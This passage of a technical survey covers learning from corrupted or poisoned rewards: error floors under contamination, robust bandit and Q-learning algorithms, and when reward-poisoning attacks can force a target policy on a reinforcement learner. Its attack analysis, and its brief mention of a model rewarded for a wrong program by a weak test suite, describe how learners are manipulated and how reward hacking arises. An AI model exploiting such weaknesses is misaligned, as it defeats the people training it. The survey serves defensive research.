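An estimator with a breakdown point near one half may become inaccurate at a smaller corrupted fraction. For distributions with a known limit on their variance, proven error guarantees stop well below one half. Bhatt and colleagues report that the largest corrupted fraction these guarantees allow is about 6 percent for Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean, 25 percent for a method that averages the rewards inside a well-chosen interval, and 36 percent for their own estimator, which limits the influence of each reward with a smooth function. They add that nobody had tried to maximize the two earlier figures, so the differences may partly reflect the proofs.

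Many rewards have a known range, and for these the useful measure is how large the estimate's error can be, not the breakdown point. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the possible range in advance makes a breakdown point of 1 easy to achieve. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

### The error floor for rewards between 0 and 1

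Under Huber contamination, let μ be the true mean, $g$ the mean of the corrupter's distribution and $m$ the mean of the observed rewards over a very long record. Then

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = \frac{m - \varepsilon g}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The analyst doesn't know $g$, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

$$\frac{m-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{m}{1-\varepsilon},$$

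where any part of the range below 0 or above 1 drops out. These are the bounds of Horowitz and Manski for errors that occur independently of the honest result. If the rewards are passes and failures, every value in the range fits the data, because a stream of independent passes and failures has no feature other than its pass rate.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and two arms of a bandit have observed means of 0.60 and 0.55. The true mean of arm A lies between 0.556 and 0.667, and that of arm B between 0.500 and 0.611. These ranges overlap, so arm B may be better. For example, A's true mean could be 0.56 if nearly all its corrupt rewards were passes, and B's could be 0.61 if nearly all its corrupt rewards were failures. Under Huber contamination, the observed means must differ by more than ε to establish which arm is better.

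The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range. For arm A this is 0.611, slightly above the observed mean, and it is off by at most 0.056. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, however many rewards it uses. This limit is the *error floor*, which equals $\varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ for pass rates that are not close to 0 or 1. The typical random error of an average of $n$ passes and failures is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.056 at 81 rewards. After a few hundred rewards, corruption accounts for most of the possible error, and collecting more rewards hardly reduces it.

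An adaptive adversary can choose whether to change honest passes or honest failures, which widens the range to the $m \pm \varepsilon$ given earlier. The range is then 0.50 to 0.70 for arm A and 0.45 to 0.65 for arm B. The observed means must differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ to establish which arm is better. If the designers know that all errors are false passes, as with a test suite that is merely too lenient, the range shrinks to between $m - \varepsilon$ and $m$. The ranges still overlap, at 0.50 to 0.60 for A and 0.45 to 0.55 for B.

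Low pass rates are especially suspect because an observed success rate below ε is compatible with no true successes. For example, if an action earns a reward in 4 percent of its attempts and ε is 0.1, its true success rate under Huber contamination could be anywhere from 0 to 0.044.

Rewards that can take more than two values carry more information. Suppose half the observed rewards are 0.5 and half are 0.7, which again gives a mean of 0.60. Under Huber contamination with an ε of 0.1, honest rewards make up nine tenths of what the analyst sees. Their mean could be as low as 0.589, if the corrupted rewards are the highest tenth, or as high as 0.611, if they are the lowest tenth. This range is a fifth as wide as the one for passes and failures.

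Horowitz and Manski prove that this one-sided trimming gives the exact limits even for rewards without a known maximum. Once the data have arrived, the largest observed values limit how far false rewards can have moved the mean. No such limit can be set before then, because one outlier can move a mean by any amount.

The limit may be of little use. Suppose the seven rewards, including the false 21,000, are a complete long-run distribution in which one reward in seven may be corrupt. Dropping the highest gives an average of 15.5, and dropping the lowest gives about 3,514. The true mean could be anywhere in between, because the analyst can't tell from the rewards alone whether the 21,000 is honest. To rule it out, the analyst has to know something about honest rewards, such as that no rewrite can save more than a second.

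### How the floor depends on what honest rewards can look like

Knowing the exact shape of the honest distribution helps, but some error is still unavoidable. In an example from Altschuler and colleagues, honest rewards are spread evenly over an interval of length 2, and only the interval's position is unknown. If ε is 0.1, a corrupter can add rewards at both ends so that the observed rewards are spread evenly over a length of 2.22. The honest interval could be anywhere inside the longer one, so its centre is uncertain by 0.11 in either direction.

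Much the same is true of Gaussian rewards. Diakonikolas and Kane show this with two worlds whose rewards follow bell curves with slightly different centres. In each world, the corrupter puts false rewards where the other world's curve is higher, until the observed distributions are the same. The corrupter can do this if the total variation distance between the two curves is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, the centres can be 0.28 apart, so any estimate of the centre is off by at least 0.14 in at least one of the two worlds.

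The median attains this floor. Suppose the corrupter places all its rewards far to the right. The observed median is then the point $x$ with half of all rewards below it, and all of those are honest. If $F(x)$ is the share of honest rewards below $x$, this means

$$(1-\varepsilon)F(x) = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

When ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.556. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 55.6 percent of the distribution lies below a point 0.14 above the centre. So the median's largest error, apart from sampling error, equals the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee. For small ε, both are about 1.25ε.

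Altschuler and colleagues work out the same error for their stronger adversaries. A prescient adversary, who knows every reward but can't choose which ones to corrupt, does no more harm to the median than an oblivious one, because the best attack is to place all the corrupted rewards far to one side, which doesn't require knowing the others. A malicious adversary can choose to corrupt honest rewards below the median, which moves the median to the point with a share of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of the honest distribution below it. For the same bell curve and an ε of 0.1, the malicious adversary raises the error from 0.14 to 0.25.

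These results don't carry over to a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. The median of such rewards is 1 whenever more than half of them are passes, so it shows only whether the pass rate is above one half. Trimming doesn't help either, because false passes get the same reward as true ones and are never outliers. Trimming also adds an error even when no rewards are corrupted. If 60 of 100 honest responses pass, dropping the ten highest and ten lowest rewards leaves 50 passes in 80, a rate of 0.625 instead of 0.6.

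### Rare large rewards

The floor rises sharply if the designers know only that the variance of honest rewards is at most σ². Diakonikolas and Kane give its order as σ√ε, and a rare jackpot is enough to prove that it can't be lower. In one world, all rewards are honest. The reward is $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} = \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{variance} = \varepsilon\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} - \sigma^2\varepsilon = \sigma^2(1-\varepsilon),$$

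so the variance stays within the limit. In the other world, the true reward is always 0, but with probability ε the corrupter replaces it with $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds. The true means differ by σ√ε, so any estimate is off by at least half of that in one of them.

For example, when σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the recorded reward for an action might be 10 about one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. If the tens are real, the action's average reward is 0.1, and if they are corrupted, it is 0. A trimmed mean that drops the top 1 percent or slightly more returns 0, which is 0.1 too low if the tens are real. An ordinary mean returns 0.1, which is 0.1 too high if they are corrupted.

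An adaptive adversary can also hide real large rewards, which Huber's model doesn't allow. If real rewards of 10 occur slightly less than one time in a hundred, the adversary can change them all to 0 and leave nothing unusual in the record.

The table gives the smallest error any estimator can guarantee under Huber contamination with unlimited data. The first row is for pass rates not close to 0 or 1.

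| What the designers know about honest rewards | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 1 | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| Any shape, standard deviation at most 1 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.16 |

The last two rows differ by a larger factor as corruption becomes rarer. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 divides the floor for bell-shaped rewards by about 100, but divides the jackpot bound by only 10. If extreme rewards are at least as rare as in a bell curve but the distribution's shape is otherwise unrestricted, the floor is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which lies between the two.

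Some honest rewards have infinite variance. Bhatt and colleagues assume a limit only on the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+s}$, where $X$ is an honest reward and $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and prove a floor on the error of order $\varepsilon^{s/(1+s)}$. With $s = 1$ this is the √ε from the jackpot example. With $s = 0.5$ and an ε of 0.01, the floor is about 0.22 instead of 0.1, up to a constant, because the assumption now allows an honest jackpot of about 22. As $s$ approaches 0, the floor hardly falls when corruption becomes rarer. The corrupted fraction that their estimator can handle also shrinks, from 36 percent at $s = 1$ to 7 percent at $s = 0.001$.

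### When nobody knows the corrupted fraction

All these floors depend on ε. Horowitz and Manski argue that anyone who uses a robust estimator is already assuming a limit on ε, because without a limit they couldn't tell whether the estimate is close to the truth or arbitrarily far from it. But the limit may be much too cautious. An engineer who allows for 10 percent of rewards being corrupt when the real figure is 0.1 percent gets a needlessly wide range.

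Bhatt and colleagues, building on an idea of Jain and colleagues, show how to avoid part of this loss of accuracy. They compute an estimate and an interval around it for the cautious limit, then for a quarter of that limit, a sixteenth and so on, with the intervals becoming narrower. They use the last estimate for which all the intervals so far still have a point in common. With high probability, every interval computed for a level at or above the real corrupted fraction contains the true mean, so these intervals all overlap. The final interval must overlap with them too, which keeps its estimate close to the true mean. Apart from sampling error and a constant factor, the result is as good as if the engineer had known the real corrupted fraction.

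The engineer still doesn't learn what fraction of the rewards is corrupted. In the jackpot example, the procedure may estimate very little corruption even though every reward of 10 is false. The error guarantee depends on the true fraction, so the estimate can be accurate without anyone knowing how accurate it is.

### Choosing an arm when the ranges overlap

A learner that has to pick the best of several arms needs only their right order, not exact estimates. Altschuler and colleagues study this problem as *contaminated best-arm identification*. They apply Huber's model to every arm, and the distribution of false rewards may differ between arms and change over time. The learner chooses which arm to pull at each step, then tries to name the one with the highest true median. The target is the median because rewards are unbounded, so false ones could shift a mean by any amount.

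Each arm's median is *partially identifiable*: even unlimited data only narrow it down to a range. Let $p_i$ be the true median of arm $i$ and $U_i$ the error that no amount of data removes, and let a star mark the best arm. What matters is the *effective gap*,

$$\tilde\Delta_i = (p_\star - U_\star) - (p_i + U_i),$$

which is the distance between the two arms after both errors have worked against the learner. Suppose two arms have bell-shaped rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and medians 0.4 apart, and ε is 0.1. Each median is uncertain by 0.14, so the effective gap is only 0.12. The number of pulls grows roughly as one over the square of the gap, so the learner needs about eleven times as many as with honest rewards. Altschuler and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the effective gap.

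The paper's main algorithm adapts a classical one, successive elimination. In each round, the learner pulls every remaining arm, updates its estimates, and drops the arms whose estimates fall below the highest by more than sampling error could explain. It repeats this until one arm is left. This works if every effective gap is positive, because the best arm's estimate then stays highest even when corruption lowers it and raises all the others.

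If an effective gap is zero or negative, no algorithm can guarantee naming the best arm more than half the time. For example, if arms A and B have observed pass rates of 0.60 and 0.55, their true rates could be 0.66 and 0.51, or 0.56 and 0.61. The observed rates are the same in both cases, so the learner names A equally often in both, however it divides its pulls. Since A is the best arm in only one case, the learner is right no more than half the time in at least one of them. Successive elimination will usually still end with a single arm, because the observed rates differ, but its answer is no longer guaranteed.

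A more careful learner drops an arm only if the top of its range lies below the bottom of another arm's range. Suppose there is also an arm C with an observed rate of 0.48, whose true rate lies between 0.422 and 0.533. The learner can drop C because A's true rate is at least 0.556. Further pulls will never show whether A or B is better, so the right output is the set {A, B}. If the learner has to choose one anyway, choosing A gives up at most 0.056 in reward per pull compared with B, while choosing B could give up as much as 0.167 compared with A.

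The order of elimination also matters. B's range overlaps with those of both A and C, although A is certainly better than C. If a learner dropped A early because B might be just as good, it would lose its only evidence against C. With uncorrupted rewards this risk is small, because slight losses at each step add up to a slight loss overall. Altschuler and colleagues note that several faster classical algorithms rely on this additive property, so they can't be adapted to contaminated rewards in the same way.

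Later work turned from medians back to means. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms for rewards whose extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve. Bhatt and colleagues extend the approach to rewards with much more frequent extremes. Their algorithm needed fewer pulls than Mukherjee and colleagues' elimination algorithm in every simulation that compared them. Both papers still require positive effective gaps, because better estimators reduce the number of pulls but can't separate arms whose ranges overlap.

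Corruption that affects all arms alike is much less harmful. If every arm's false rewards come from the same distribution, with mean $g$, each observed mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_i + \varepsilon g$, so the arms keep their order and the differences between them shrink by only a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Altschuler and colleagues make the corresponding point about medians. With such corruption, the learner could trust the order of its observed means, but it would have to know from another source that the corruption is the same for every arm.

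### When most of the rewards are corrupt

When more than half of the rewards are corrupted, a corrupter can build a false cluster as large and as regular as the honest one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) asks whether such false clusters are the only obstacle. If they are, a method could return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is good. Balcan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2008 as *list-decodable learning*. In this setting, the honest share of the data, $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$, may be far below one half.

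Suppose a quarter of the rewards are honest and cluster around 5. The corrupter can use the other three quarters to build similar clusters around 20, 40 and 60. No method can tell which of the four clusters is honest, but a list of their four averages contains a good answer. The corrupter can't make the list much longer, because each plausible candidate must be supported by a quarter of the data. Candidates that are far apart can share very little of that data, so their number is at most a small multiple of $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the honest fraction. False rewards that don't form a large enough cluster produce no candidate, and those that mix with the honest cluster can shift its average only by a limited amount.

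The size of the error again depends on the shape of the honest data. If the variance is known only to be at most σ², Charikar and colleagues get an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. For bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1, later methods reached an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ with a list whose length is of order $1/\alpha$. That error is larger than 1 when α is small, so even the best answer on the list may be more than one standard deviation off.

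Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can buy any accuracy. For data with many coordinates, they prove that a list of

$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\eta^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates is enough to guarantee one within a distance η of the true mean. They also prove that no method can do with a list of lower order. The length doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but it rises steeply with accuracy, since halving η raises the length of the list to about its fourth power. A single average reward has only one coordinate and is much easier. One can take each answer on the short list and add evenly spaced values around it, and halving the error then only doubles the length. A small number of trusted rewards can pick the right answer from either kind of list.

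For passes and failures, a list of this kind adds nothing, because there are no clusters to find. But since each reward must be 0 or 1, the observed pass rate can limit the possible honest pass rates even when more than half the rewards are corrupt. Suppose 60 percent are corrupt under Huber contamination. If the observed pass rate is 0.50, the honest rate can be anything from 0 to 1. If the observed rate is 0.90, corrupt rewards can account for at most 0.60 of it. The other 0.30 must come from the honest 40 percent of rewards, so the honest pass rate is at least 0.75.

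## How much corruption a learner can survive when it chooses its own data

For a fixed data set, the possible error depends on the fraction of rewards that are corrupt. When the learner chooses what to try next, the timing of the corruption also matters, because a good learner soon stops trying anything that looks bad.

Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner has a million rounds. Establishing a gap of Δ between two arms takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of each, ignoring constants, or about 1,400 for a gap of 0.1. In a fixed record of a million rewards between 0 and 1, corrupting 1,400 of them moves the average by at most 0.0014. But a learner that chooses its own data may judge the better arm only by its first 1,400 pulls. A corrupter who controls the rewards from those pulls, which are 0.14 percent of the run, can make the learner drop the arm permanently.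 The learner then loses an average of 0.1 in almost every later round, or about 100,000 in total.

### Bandits with a corruption budget

Given a limit $C$ on the total corruption, a learner can protect itself by dropping arms more slowly. After $n$ pulls, corruption can have moved an arm's average by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues add $C/n$ to the usual margin for sampling error. If $C$ is 1,000 and two arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the learner needs more than 20,000 pulls of each arm before it can drop the worse one. Pulling the worse arm that often loses about 2,000 in expected reward, even if no reward is corrupted.

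The main algorithm avoids this and doesn't need to know C. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of successive elimination, called layers, and in each round it picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Each layer uses data only from the rounds in which it was picked. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs in about one round in a thousand, so it receives only about one unit of corruption and behaves almost as if all the rewards were uncorrupted. This works because the corrupter has to act before the learner picks a layer. The faster layers, which are picked more often, settle on an arm early and may be wrong. When a slower layer drops an arm, all the faster ones must drop it too, which eventually corrects their mistakes.

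The correction can take a long time because layer 10 still needs about 1,400 pulls of the worse arm, and the faster layers may pull that arm a thousand times as often in the meantime. The regret bound is therefore roughly C times the regret with uncorrupted rewards. That regret is about $\log T/\Delta$, or 140 in the example, so a C of 1,000 gives a bound of 140,000. This bound guarantees nothing, since always pulling the worse arm gives a regret of only 100,000.

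Gupta and colleagues replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm never drops an arm. It works in epochs whose length grows roughly fourfold each time, and in each epoch it pulls an arm about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ times, where $\hat\Delta$ is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch alone. An arm that looks bad gets few pulls, but enough to recover if it looked bad only because of corruption. Corruption of $C_m$ in an epoch of $N_m$ rounds shifts the estimates by at most about $2C_m/N_m$. Creating a false gap of 0.1 in an epoch of 10,000 rounds therefore takes about 500 units, and the effect fades unless the corrupter spends more in the next, longer epoch. The regret is of order

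$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^\star} \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of arms and $i^\star$ the best one. In the example this is about 2,000 plus the honest regret. Gupta and colleagues show that their algorithm really can lose an amount of order $KC$, and left open whether another could avoid the factor $K$ without further assumptions.

A loss of order C is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and a corrupter makes them look identical for the first C rounds. Every learner has to guess during those rounds, so in the worse of the two arrangements it loses at least C/2 on average.

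Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C for regret computed from the corrupted rewards, provided that the learner's regret with honest rewards grows only as log T. If all rewards are honest and arm B is slightly worse than arm A, such a learner can pull B only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times. If the run is divided into stretches, each several times as long as the one before, the number of stretches also grows as log T. In at least one of them, therefore, the learner pulls B only a few times, and this number does not grow with T. If B is instead the better arm, but a corrupter makes it look worse until that stretch begins, the learner has seen the same kind of rewards as in the honest case and enters the stretch behaving the same way. With a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows, the few honest rewards it then gets from B don't change its behaviour, and it keeps choosing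 A throughout a stretch that is longer than the whole corrupted period. Knowing C in advance doesn't help if the corruption may also be zero.

Later algorithms closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) credits Zimmert and Seldin (2021) with a regret of order

$$C + \sum_{\Delta_i>0} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

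which has no factor $K$ in front of C. Their algorithm keeps a probability of choosing each arm and adjusts these probabilities as rewards come in. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also matches the lower bounds of order log T and C, without knowing C. In the example, the bound is now about 1,140, again leaving out constants.

Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, give a regret bound of order $R + \sqrt{CR}$ under corruption, where $R$ is their bound for honest rewards. With an $R$ of 140 and a $C$ of 1,000, the additional term is about 370. This looks like a better result because they compute regret from the corrupted rewards. Converting it to true rewards adds a term of order $C$. Their result does not contradict the lower bound of Lykouris and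 colleagues, which concerns the loss in individual runs. Ito and colleagues bound an average, in which runs where the learner happens to beat the best arm offset bad ones.

Even when an adversary chooses every reward, their algorithm guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, but only relative to the arm with the best *observed* total. If most rewards are false, that may be the wrong arm, and the guarantee does not limit how much true reward the learner loses.

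### A corrupter who sees the learner's choice

In all these results, the corrupter has to act before it knows which arm the learner will pull. A corrupter that sees the choice first can do far more with the same budget. If the learner pulls an arm in only 1 percent of rounds, a corrupter that can't see the choice has to alter that arm's reward in about 100 rounds for the learner to receive one false reward, while a corrupter that sees the choice has to alter it only once.

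The difference is especially harmful to algorithms that correct for unequal sampling by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. A reward from the rare arm then counts a hundredfold, and so does any corruption in it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) avoids this division. It studies linear bandits, in which $d$ known numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. With a known budget C, its algorithm has a regret of order

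$$d\sqrt{T} + dC .$$

With ten such numbers, a million rounds and a C of 1,000, each term is 10,000, so the corruption doubles the loss.

The outcome is much worse if the learner doesn't know C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses a trade-off proved in 2022 for rewards without noise and extends it to rewards with Gaussian noise. If a learner's regret with uncorrupted rewards is at most $R_T$, and $R_T$ grows more slowly than T, corruption of order $R_T/d$ can make its regret grow in proportion to T. If $R_T$ is 10,000 and $d$ is 10, this is again a budget of about 1,000. That much corruption doubles the regret of a learner that knows the budget, but it may prevent a learner that doesn't know it from ever learning to act well.

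A learner with lower regret on honest data is easier to mislead because it tries apparently bad actions less often, so a corrupter needs to alter fewer rewards. Giving the algorithm a generous upper limit on C is safe but raises its guaranteed regret bound even when no rewards are corrupted. Some methods work without a known C if the corrupter must choose its corruptions before the learner makes its random choices.

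### Q-learning with corrupted rewards

In a Markov decision process, a false reward can also distort the value of other states, because the learner values a state partly for the rewards it can reach from there. Q-learning, a classical algorithm, estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of a state and an action: the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, the learner updates its estimate to

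$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where α is a small step size. One huge false reward spoils $Q(s,a)$, and the maximum then carries the error back to every state from which the learner can reach $s$.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) makes Q-learning robust to Huber contamination. The corrupted fraction ε must be below one half, but corrupted rewards may be of any size and may depend on the state-action pair and the full history. Uncorrupted rewards need only have finite variance, so they can occasionally be very large. The data come from a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state, so corrupted rewards can't drive the learner away from the best action as they can in a bandit, but Maity and Mitra measure only the accuracy of the final estimates, not the reward lost during learning.

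Their learner stores all the rewards it has received for each pair. Whenever it visits a pair, it computes a trimmed mean of that pair's rewards and uses this in the update instead of the latest reward. A trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, though, and over a long run even a rare failure could put an error of unlimited size into the table. The learner therefore replaces the trimmed mean with 0 if its absolute value exceeds a threshold,

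$$G_t = \tilde\sigma + c\,\bar\sigma\,\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + s_t\big), \qquad s_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta_1)}{3\lambda_{\min}\,t}} .$$

Here $s_t$ allows for sampling error after $t$ steps, $c$ is a constant, $\bar\sigma$ is a bound on the standard deviation of honest rewards, $\tilde\sigma$ is the larger of $\bar\sigma$ and a bound on their means, and $\delta_1$ is the failure probability allowed for each estimate. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the share of steps the learner spends on its least visited pair. The threshold shrinks as data accumulate. The learner would reject good estimates if the threshold were too tight and accept extreme ones if it were too loose.

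During an initial period the threshold is 0, so the learner treats every reward as 0 while it collects data. With 100 equally visited pairs, a million steps and a 5 percent overall chance of failure, the formula for this period gives about 134,000 steps. Afterwards, with high probability, the threshold never rejects anything, since it is there only for the rare event in which trimming fails.

After T steps, the largest error in the table is at most of order

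$$\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\lambda_{\min}^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a small term for the starting values. The left-hand term is the usual error of Q-learning and disappears with more data. The other is an error floor. It depends on how often rewards are false but not on how large the false ones are.

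Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A problem with one state and one action is enough to see why, as Maity and Mitra point out in their conference slides. In the jackpot example from the previous section, two worlds produce the same observed rewards although their true means differ by $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Repeating the action forever gives an expected discounted total equal to the mean reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the two true values of $Q$ differ by $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Any estimate is off by at least half that difference in one of the worlds. If $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is 10, while a reward of 1 at every step would total 100.

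The upper and lower bounds depend on ε, γ and the spread of the rewards in the same way, but only the upper bound contains $1/\lambda_{\min}$. With 1,000 state-action pairs, this factor is at least 1,000. Maity and Mitra attribute it to the difficulty of estimating the reward of a rarely visited pair from corrupt data. But once the learner has visited a pair often enough, their bound on the error of its reward estimate has the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term however rare the pair is. The factor may therefore come partly from the proof. The lower bound doesn't settle this, because its proof assumes an easier setting in which the learner observes every pair at every step.

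Rarely visited pairs are vulnerable if a corrupter can choose which rewards to corrupt. If the learner visits a pair 100 times in a million steps, 51 false rewards are a majority of the evidence about that pair but only about 0.005 percent of the run. Maity and Mitra's model excludes such targeting because every visit has the same independent probability of corruption.

If uncorrupted rewards contain no noise, the error floor disappears. Suppose a delivery is always worth exactly 5. As long as fewer than half of its recorded rewards are false, their median is exactly 5, so the learner recovers the true reward and continues as ordinary Q-learning would. This is consistent with the lower bound, which is zero when the standard deviation is zero. But the median is false if every visit gives the same false reward, as happens to the robot in the shower and to a model that repeats a wrong program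 accepted by a weak test suite.

The algorithm needs ε, or an upper bound on it, as input, and a looser bound weakens the guarantee. It also needs $\lambda_{\min}$. It doesn't need the scale of uncorrupted rewards, because a threshold that grows with time eventually exceeds any fixed scale and gives nearly the same bound. When the data come from one continuous run, consecutive steps are correlated, so the learner uses only every τ-th step. This multiplies the sampling error by about $\sqrt\tau$ and leaves the corruption term unchanged. In simulations on small standard problems such as grid worlds, ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust versions came close to the correct values.

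### Corrupting whole episodes

A user who sets out to mislead a chatbot controls more than single rewards, because what the user writes also determines what happens next in the conversation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, therefore let an adaptive adversary change both the rewards and the next states in up to a fraction ε of all episodes. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a policy within

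$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best, even with unlimited data. The adversary can make one of two environments look like the other, and no policy is good in both.

Their positive results concern natural policy gradient, which alternates between fitting predictions and updating the policy. It runs a batch of episodes and fits a linear formula that predicts later reward from features of the state and the action, then makes actions with high predictions more probable. If false rewards stay between 0 and 1, a corrupted fraction ε adds order ε to the squared error of the predictions, and the loss from acting on these predictions grows as the square root of the squared error. The unmodified method therefore finds a policy within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best.

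For false rewards of unlimited size, Zhang and colleagues add a filter that repeatedly fits the formula and discards data points that pull the fit unusually hard in one direction. This limits the squared error to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the final loss to order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. If one episode in 10,000 is corrupt, the three rates, before problem-dependent factors, are 0.0001 for the lower bound, 0.01 for bounded false rewards and 0.1 for unbounded ones. Neither method requires knowing ε.

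Zhang and colleagues left open how much of the gap between these rates is unavoidable. At least for unbounded rewards, some of it must be. They assume only that honest rewards have limited variance, so the jackpot example applies to episodes of a single step. A learner choosing between the possible jackpot and a safe reward of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/2$ must incur a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in one of the two worlds.

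The guarantees also assume that the learner can start episodes from a wide enough range of states and actions. If it has to explore instead, the best guarantee in the paper is of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and one corrupt episode in 10,000, this is about 27, far too large to be useful. It is unknown how much of this loss is inherent in exploration.

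In practice the filter did better than the theory guarantees. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 1 percent of the episodes in six simulated robot tasks and compared the filtered method with a standard one. Under the most damaging corruption they tried, the standard method failed completely, while the filtered one did about as well as with uncorrupted data. In a separate test, the standard method taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards. On the hardest task, a humanoid robot, the filter caught more of the false data as the false rewards got larger, so it mainly missed small ones, which did little harm even without a filter.

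### Environments that limit what false rewards can achieve

A corrupter may want the learner to adopt a particular target policy, but in some environments it can't achieve this with only a small total change to the rewards. The attacks researchers study usually leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged. Otherwise the corrupter would have to keep changing rewards for as long as the learner followed the target policy, and the total change would grow in proportion to T.

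Under this restriction, a known range for rewards can protect the learner. Suppose a robot at a fork can go left, where two steps give a reward of 0.1 each, or right, into a room where pressing a button gives a reward of 1. The target policy is to go left at the fork and to press the button if the robot is ever in the room. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a corrupter can at most set the reward for the step right to 0. Going right and pressing the button still gives a total of 1, compared with 0.2 for going left. With unbounded rewards, a large enough penalty for going right would give going left the higher total.

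*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when rewards are bounded, for some environments and target policies, no manipulation of rewards alone succeeds under this restriction. When rewards are unbounded, corruption of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to impose any target policy on any learner whose regret has the best possible order. Over a million episodes, this is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A corrupter who can also change the learner's actions can do the same even when rewards are bounded.

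*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear Markov decision processes, in which known features of a state and action determine the reward and the next state through linear formulas. The test is a convex quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It considers all linear reward functions of limited size that leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged, and finds the largest margin by which one of them makes those actions better than every alternative in every state the target policy visits.

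If the margin is positive, the environment is attackable. A learner whose average regret tends to zero takes actions outside the target policy less and less often, so the total corruption grows more slowly than T. If the margin is zero or negative, the environment is *intrinsically robust*, which means that forcing the target policy requires corruption proportional to T, even against a standard learner with no defences.

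The robustness comes from knowing how the rewards for different actions are related. Suppose a delivery robot can carry one parcel for a reward of 0.3 or two for 0.6, and it knows that reward is proportional to the number of parcels. A corrupter that wants it to carry one has to keep intervening, because every honest reward for a single parcel confirms a rate of 0.3 per parcel, which implies 0.6 for two and leads the robot back to carrying two. A robot that learned the two rewards separately would not have this protection, because its few trials with two parcels would be its only evidence about their reward.

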